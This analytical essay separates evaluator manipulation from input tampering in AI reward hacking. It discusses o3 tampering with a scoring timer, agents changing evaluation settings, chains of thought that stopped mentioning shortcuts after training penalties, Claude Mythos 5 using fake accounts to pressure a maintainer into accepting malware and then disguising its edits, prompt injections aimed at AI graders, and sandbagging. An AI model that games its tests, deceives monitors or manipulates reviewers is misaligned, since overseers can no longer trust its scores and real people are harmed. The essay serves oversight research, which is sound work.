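METR estimated that o3 has a 50% chance of completing a task about an hour and a half long. It gave a score of 0 to attempts in which it found successful tampering. Any tampering it missed would have made the estimate too high.

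A bad result can produce the same pattern in the two-swap test without any tampering. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an agent whose code for a small set of real software tasks often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed a manual review. A second judge who saw only the test results would also have approved the code, though every result could have been genuine.

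### Changed settings and genuine evidence

An agent can also interfere with the scoring procedure without altering the evidence. OpenAI's account of events on July 19, 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), describes five agents that ran commands on the company's research computers, changing evaluation settings and retrieving private grading code.

The effect of such a change depends on which setting the agent changes. Suppose it lowers the pass mark from 80 to 20. The judge reads a genuine log, reasons soundly and gives the work 35, and the procedure records a pass. Replacing the judge wouldn't remove the error, because a new judge who gave the work 30 would also pass it. Replacing the evidence wouldn't help either, because it was already genuine. The same was true when the kitchen robot overwrote the manager's mark. But if the setting were part of an automatic judge,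 such as the weight it gives to each test, a clean copy of that judge would remove the error. Everitt and colleagues would call both changes of setting reward-function tampering.

Because the evidence is still genuine, the developers can restore the settings and grade the work again. Regrading would not help in the timing case because the scoring rule would still receive the false runtime, so the developers would have to rerun the program with a working timer.

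Retrieving the grading code changes neither the score nor the evidence, but an agent can learn from the code what the judge checks, which would help it prepare misleading evidence later.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read these steps, often with another model's help, to find out how the model reached its result. OpenAI found that monitors that read the chain of thought were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only the model's actions. METR gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor almost always detected from the chain of thought that the model had used it.

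Google reported in October 2026 that it had accidentally weakened this kind of evidence. In one of the incidents it disclosed, a penalty for taking shortcuts during a training run also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the new model.

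During training, features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A team that only counted the words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming much rarer.

To see what this means for someone reading the reasoning, suppose that the model initially took shortcuts in 200 of every 1,000 runs. Suppose also that their number grew by the same 26% as the signs in the solutions, and that the model never mentioned a shortcut it had not taken. The figures would then be:

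| Out of 1,000 runs | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 178 | 160 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 22 | 92 |
| Runs whose reasoning mentions no shortcut | 822 | 840 |
| Share of those runs that contain a shortcut | 3% | 11% |

A run with clean-looking reasoning would be about four times as likely to contain a shortcut as before. A judge who knows only whether the reasoning mentions a shortcut can reach a balanced accuracy of at most $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is the share of shortcuts that the model mentions. That share falls from 0.888 to 0.636, so the bound falls from 0.944 to 0.818.

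None of this requires the model to plan a deception. Suppose it takes the same shortcut in two practice runs but happens to mention it in its reasoning only in the first. If the first run is penalized and the second keeps the full reward, training makes runs like the second more likely, even if the model has no representation of anyone reading its reasoning.

The penalty can fail to encourage honest work for the same reason. If a shortcut earns a reward of 1, honest work on a hard task earns 0.5 on average, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.8, then a shortcut that the model mentions earns 0.2. That is less than honest work earns, but a shortcut the model doesn't mention still earns 1. Something similar happened to the agent that Uesato and colleagues trained against a tampering detector.

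Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so its percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon.

This case behaves like input tampering in the two-swap test. A more careful reader might notice a gap in the argument but cannot find an admission that the model never wrote. Examining the solutions reveals what the reasoning leaves out, because they still contained signs of the shortcuts.

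OpenAI also measured how well o3 could follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. The success rate fell toward 1% for longer chains. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its chain of thought better than any other current model. A model with little control should have difficulty falsifying its reasoning on purpose. But low control doesn't protect against a misplaced penalty in training, which changes what the model tends to write whether or not the model could make that change on request.

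Other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses several incidents at the AI company Anthropic. Redwood Research warns that such training can hide how models game their tests and make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental. If developers use an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, that model could partly inherit the problem. But Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on chains of thought, and Redwood Research does not consider the incidents representative of the company's safety work.

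The usual advice is not to train on any signal that reveals misbehaviour. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, because training on such a signal teaches the model to defeat it. Google cites its own incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### How often, and why

How often reward hacking occurs depends heavily on the task, so these cases don't establish a general rate. METR found reward hacking in roughly 1% of all o3's attempts, compared with 21% of its attempts to speed up the graphics operation. The second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 runs. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would extend from about 9% to 40%.

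Instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. For *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer spent a week repeating a different task from the same benchmark. The model cheated in all of the first ten runs. After the engineer added an instruction, seven out of ten runs looked like genuine attempts. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a rate from one set-up may not apply to another.

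Motives are harder to establish. METR concludes from the written reasoning of the models it tested that they knew cheating went against the users' intentions and cheated anyway. This is good evidence that the models did not misunderstand the task, but it does not show what they were trying to achieve. It also depends on the chain of thought, which training can distort if it penalizes what models write there.

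Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports a case from later METR research in which an internal OpenAI model was told to use a particular piece of software, ignored the instruction, and erased the evidence of how it had reached its result. The model may have been hiding its disobedience from people, or it may have learned that such traces lower a score. In either case, a judge asked whether the model followed the instruction would need an independent record of the programs it ran. Determining which explanation is right takes an experiment, such as the one in which Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader.

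Testers can ignore the model's motive, as NIST does, when deciding whether to trust a score, but anyone predicting what the model will do outside the test still needs to know why it cheated.

### Tampering that nobody noticed

In the controlled tests of judges, the researchers knew the true outcome of every run. Ordinary testers don't, so their reports include only the tampering they caught. The timing case involved an implausible score, and the silent shortcuts left signs in the solutions. A forgery that matched genuine evidence in every detail would have been recorded as a success.

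The detected cases alone don't reveal how many METR missed. The true rate of attempted reward hacking by o3 was about 1% if METR's methods caught every attempt, but about 5% if they caught one in five. OpenAI makes a similar point about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides how capable it is. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but might not have been able to detect it there.

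One solution is to use tasks that testers already know can't be passed honestly, so they can count any pass as cheating without seeing how the model did it. NIST describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. But these rates come from tasks where the only alternative to cheating is to fail, and a model might cheat much less often on tasks it can solve.

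### Records the agent cannot write

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, told agents to cheat and found that some altered records and planted explanations still got past an added AI judge. Their repair therefore included a log that the agents could not write. A separate program keeps such a log, which gives the judge genuine evidence. In the kitchen, the log would be a camera that belongs to the manager and sends its pictures straight to her, so the robot could no longer substitute last Tuesday's photograph.

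A protected log would also have helped in the case of the erased evidence, provided it recorded which programs the agent ran. It would not have been enough in the timing case, because it would only have preserved the timer's false reading. Both the timer and the file that stores its results have to be out of the agent's reach.

A secure log can't include reasoning that the model never wrote. If training penalizes a model's chain of thought, the model may stop mentioning a shortcut it takes, and developers won't find any mention of it even if they store every word securely. To preserve that evidence, they have to avoid penalizing the chain of thought during training.

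A protected log also preserves the agent's own statements, whether or not they are true. If the agent writes an innocent explanation beside an incriminating command, the judge receives a genuine record of both and has to decide whether to believe the explanation. This makes planted explanations hard to classify as either manipulation or tampering.

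## Cases that fit both descriptions

Planted explanations and other mixed cases prompt the objection that the line between evaluator manipulation and input tampering is too slippery to use.

The benchmark paper by Roger and colleagues lets measurement tampering count as either reward tampering or specification gaming (exploiting a badly specified goal), depending on how precisely one defines the reward function. In a published comment, one commenter makes the same complaint about these neighbouring categories, asking what then separates measurement tampering from specification gaming in general, but still considers the problem important.

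Some of this overlap is harmless. Everitt and colleagues treat input tampering as one kind of gaming, much as forgery is one kind of fraud, and a narrow category can be useful within a wider one. A more troubling problem is that an event can change category when somebody redefines the reward function. Even so, people can use the distinction to predict which repair will work if they first settle what counts as the evaluator, over what period, and how much variation in the evidence they will accept.

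### Three choices that move the boundary

Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. This is input tampering if the evaluator is only the program that compares the reported position with the destination, but if the evaluator includes the receiver, the fault is in the evaluator. The engineers have to fix the receiver in either case. The same choice about what to count as the evaluator arose when o3 tampered with the timer inside a scoring function.

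Everitt and colleagues accept that their own definition depends on such choices. The standard mathematical model of an agent and its environment is not enough to identify reward-function tampering. One must also specify which part of the environment is the reward function and what its users assume, such as the assumption that the agent will leave the function's code alone. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, for example, the setting tiles are ordinary tiles until someone interprets them as part of the reward function.

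The classification can depend on the period considered, because a judge's beliefs today come partly from evidence it received in previous months. A false report can be input tampering on the day it arrives and later cause a fault in the judge.

The last choice concerns the "intended range of variation" in the evidence, a term from Everitt and colleagues. Suppose the kitchen robot brightens its night photographs. Slight brightening makes crumbs easier to see, but too much washes them out. Everitt and colleagues loosely define the relation between the floor and the photograph by how a change to the floor beforehand would affect the photograph. If someone could scatter a handful of crumbs without changing the brightened picture, the robot has clearly brightened it too much. If the picture hides only the smallest crumbs, the manager has to decide whether she is willing to miss them.

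### Fake supporters for a code change

In July 2026, an agent falsified evidence of support to pressure a person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, 10 of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its model Claude Mythos 5.

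Constantin (2026) also reports on the most serious run in a news article, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code to a GitHub project that it believed the machine downloaded. The project was unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 then created fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

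Here the maintainer judges the code. Support from several accounts normally suggests that several people want the change, but one agent controlled all of these accounts, so their support was false evidence. It also put pressure on the maintainer, which can sway even someone who has no doubts about the facts.

Because the maintainer refused the code, there is no mistaken verdict to test. Suppose another maintainer had accepted it because they took the accounts for independent reviewers. An equally trusting replacement would have made the same mistake, and learning who ran the accounts would have corrected it. If that maintainer had instead accepted the code just to end an argument, a more stubborn replacement would have refused it on the same evidence. Learning who ran the accounts might have helped in this case too, by removing the pressure.

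According to AISI, a member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. This kind of check doesn't depend on how many accounts support the change.

In a follow-up study reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. They counted creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer as separate stages of an attack. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Models sometimes tried to deliver the code without first influencing a reviewer, so creating a fake identity and influencing a reviewer do not always occur together.

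An agent can also pressure an evaluator without offering false support. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. Better evidence about the code would not have relieved that pressure, but handing the decision to another reviewer might have.

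### A note that makes a false claim

Suppose tonight's photographs show dark specks on the kitchen floor. The specks are crumbs, but the robot's note confidently describes them as a pattern in the vinyl. The manager believes the note and gives a 5.

Changing the note's claim and its persuasive tone one at a time can separate their effects. If the note keeps its confident tone but correctly identifies the specks as crumbs, she will lower her mark. If it keeps the false claim but uses neutral wording, she may well still give a 5, which would mean that the claim caused the error.

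Whether a better judge would help depends on the other evidence. Last week's photographs might show the same vinyl without any specks, and a careful judge would compare them. In that case, either a better judge or a truthful note would correct the mark. If there are no earlier photographs and the crumbs look like a common vinyl pattern, even a careful judge cannot check the claim unless someone looks at the floor. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* had the easier case, because genuine screenshots contradicted the agent's invented progress.

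The same problem arises when an AI monitor reads an agent's reasoning. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often supported this claim by inferring from a CLAUDE.md file in the project that the maintainer was an AI agent. The inference was invalid because a human who uses an AI coding assistant could have the same file. A careful monitor could reject it without further information, but a less careful one might accept that the attack was permitted. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic noted that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

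Mythos 5 may not have been trying to fool a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with its task. They edited its summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and outside the test. With more edits, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. A monitor needs the same fix whether the false claim is a lie, a mistake or a rationalisation.

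### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Suppose a software agent's log accurately shows three failed tests, but the agent has added a line telling graders to record a pass. This is a *prompt injection*, a hidden instruction meant to manipulate an AI system that reads it. During the July incident, the agent involved tried to plant instructions where it expected AI coding assistants, rather than graders, to find and carry them out.

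If an AI judge obeys an instruction written in the log, a clean copy of the log would correct the verdict, and so would a judge that treats everything in the log as material to assess and never as an order. Swapping the evidence therefore corrects the verdict only if the swap removes the instruction. Replacing only false statements about the run would leave the log unchanged, because it contains none, and the judge would still obey the instruction.

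The extra line is evaluator manipulation, even though it reached the judge through the evidence. The judge had the facts it needed and reasoned badly about them. The line does not meet the definition of input tampering because it does not affect how the log reports the tests. A successful run would still have shown three passes.

A judge that gathers its own evidence can face manipulation and then tampered inputs. Suppose a line of text directs the judge to a file of forged results. The line manipulates the judge into opening the file, and the forged results then mislead it. A judge that ignores instructions might still open the file during a routine check and be misled.

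### Ten weeks of false reports

Suppose a manager in another building has never seen the kitchen. For ten weeks she receives only a weekly written report, and every report mentions the speckled pattern that does not exist. The robot then starts sending photographs, all of them genuine.

At first, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the vinyl has such a pattern. She assumes the reports are honest and independent, and treats each one as twice as likely if the pattern exists as if it doesn't. Ten reports multiply the odds by $2^{10}$, from 1:9 to 1,024:9, so she becomes 99% sure the pattern exists.

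The first photograph shows dark specks. Suppose she knows that the robot leaves the floor dirty on 20% of nights, and that both crumbs and the pattern would always show up as specks. If $q$ is her probability that the pattern exists, the chance that the floor is dirty is

$$P(\text{dirty} \mid \text{specks}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8q}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, this is 71%. With $q = 0.99$, it is 20%, almost exactly what it was before she saw the photograph, even though the photograph is genuine and she has reasoned correctly from what she believes.

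If the test covers only tonight, the fault is in the judge, because the photograph is genuine and someone who never received the reports would suspect crumbs. Over all ten weeks, the fault is in the evidence, because another sensible manager who received the same reports would have reached the same belief, and truthful reports would have prevented that belief.

A simulated human judge who never met the robot can therefore correct tonight's mark only if the developers leave out the old reports as background. Similarly, the harmless policy in Everitt and colleagues' counterfactual method must start before the first false report, because a policy that starts tonight leaves the manager's mistaken belief in place.

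### A judge trained on the agent's own answers

A simulated judge built from this manager's later marks could reflect her belief in the pattern without being given a report. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied another way an agent's output can affect its judge. In RLHF, people usually compare answers from the model in training, so that model influences the examples from which its reward model learns. Each comparison records which answer is better, but not why.

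The researchers trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained "can you", it was about equally likely to give a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 stood in for human annotators and ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt.

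In 41.21% of GPT-4.1's pairs, only the better answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the worse one did. When people did the labelling, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's pairs then scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of new pairs whose content was otherwise similar. GPT-4.1 chose the answer without the word in 79.4% of such pairs, so the reward model had learned a preference that GPT-4.1 did not have.

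When the researchers trained the language model with this reward, the share of its answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%. *Best-of-N sampling*, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation.

Hahm and colleagues also varied the model and the judge separately, which amounts to a two-swap test:

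| Model that writes the answers | Judge that scores them | Share of answers that mention "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Quality strongly linked to "AI" | Trained on that model's answers | Rises from 20% to 60% (best of 16) |
| Quality strongly linked to "AI" | Four outside reward models with no preference for "AI" | Rises |
| Quality weakly linked to "AI" | Trained on that model's answers | Rises from 11.0% to 33.2% (best of 16) |
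| Negligible link | Trained on that model's answers | Does not rise |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B | Outside reward model | Falls from 15.6% (best of 4) to 13.4% (best of 16) |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B | Trained on answers with the strong link | Rises from 10.0% to 21.4% (reinforcement learning) |

The two Qwen3-4B rows point to a fault in the judge. A judge trained on another model's skewed answers amplified the word, but an outside judge did not. The same happened with Llama-3.2-3B, with a smaller rise, from 11.0% to 15.0%. The two Qwen3-4B tests used different training methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

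The outside judges failed with the original model for another reason. Suppose 45% of a model's answers are good and mention "AI", while the rest are poor and do not. A judge who cares only about quality finds at least one good answer 70% of the time with two draws and 91% with four. The word becomes more common in the answers the judge picks, even though the judge has no preference for it. In a version of the experiment without the trigger phrase, the measured shares were 65.0% for two draws and 81.6% for four.

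Neither evaluator manipulation nor input tampering describes this well. The outside judges saw complete, genuine answers and usually preferred the better ones, but the better answers also tended to carry the bias. *Alignment Tampering* therefore concludes that changing the reward model is not enough. Developers have to separate quality from the bias when they generate, label or train on answers.

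Three reward models designed to resist such problems did not solve this one. In reinforcement learning, the bias still reached 100% with one of them. The other two limited it to 59% and 67%, but answer quality improved much less.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. If it does, even a rare link may be enough, since mixing 5% skewed pairs into ordinary data produced amplification comparable to that of the original data. Amplification also doesn't require the model to detect that it is being trained.

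### Does the distinction predict the repair?

With the judge and the period fixed, the distinction makes these predictions:

| Case | Repair that should work | Repair that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| A false note tonight that no other evidence contradicts | An independent look at the floor | A judge who ignores the note's tone |
| An accurate log with an order to the judge | A judge that never takes orders from a log | A tamper-proof record of the tests, if the judge still reads the order |
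| A genuine photograph tonight, after ten weeks of false reports | A judge who never received the reports | A tamper-proof camera |
| An ordinary model scored by a judge that learned from skewed answers | A judge trained on other data | Checking that the new answers are genuine |

The predictions for the note, the log and the photograph follow from the definitions, but none of the experiments on judges described earlier tested them with falsified records. The experiments with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B support the prediction that replacing the skewed judge with a different one will work.

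The original model in *Alignment Tampering* is a harder test of the distinction. The swaps correctly indicated that a new judge would not be enough and that the answers had to change. But they did not fully explain what went wrong, and someone who took the pattern as proof of falsified evidence would have looked for a forgery that did not exist.

The reply would also be empty if people could choose the boundaries after seeing which repair worked. So the car's engineers, for example, have to decide before they run the test whether the receiver is part of the judge.
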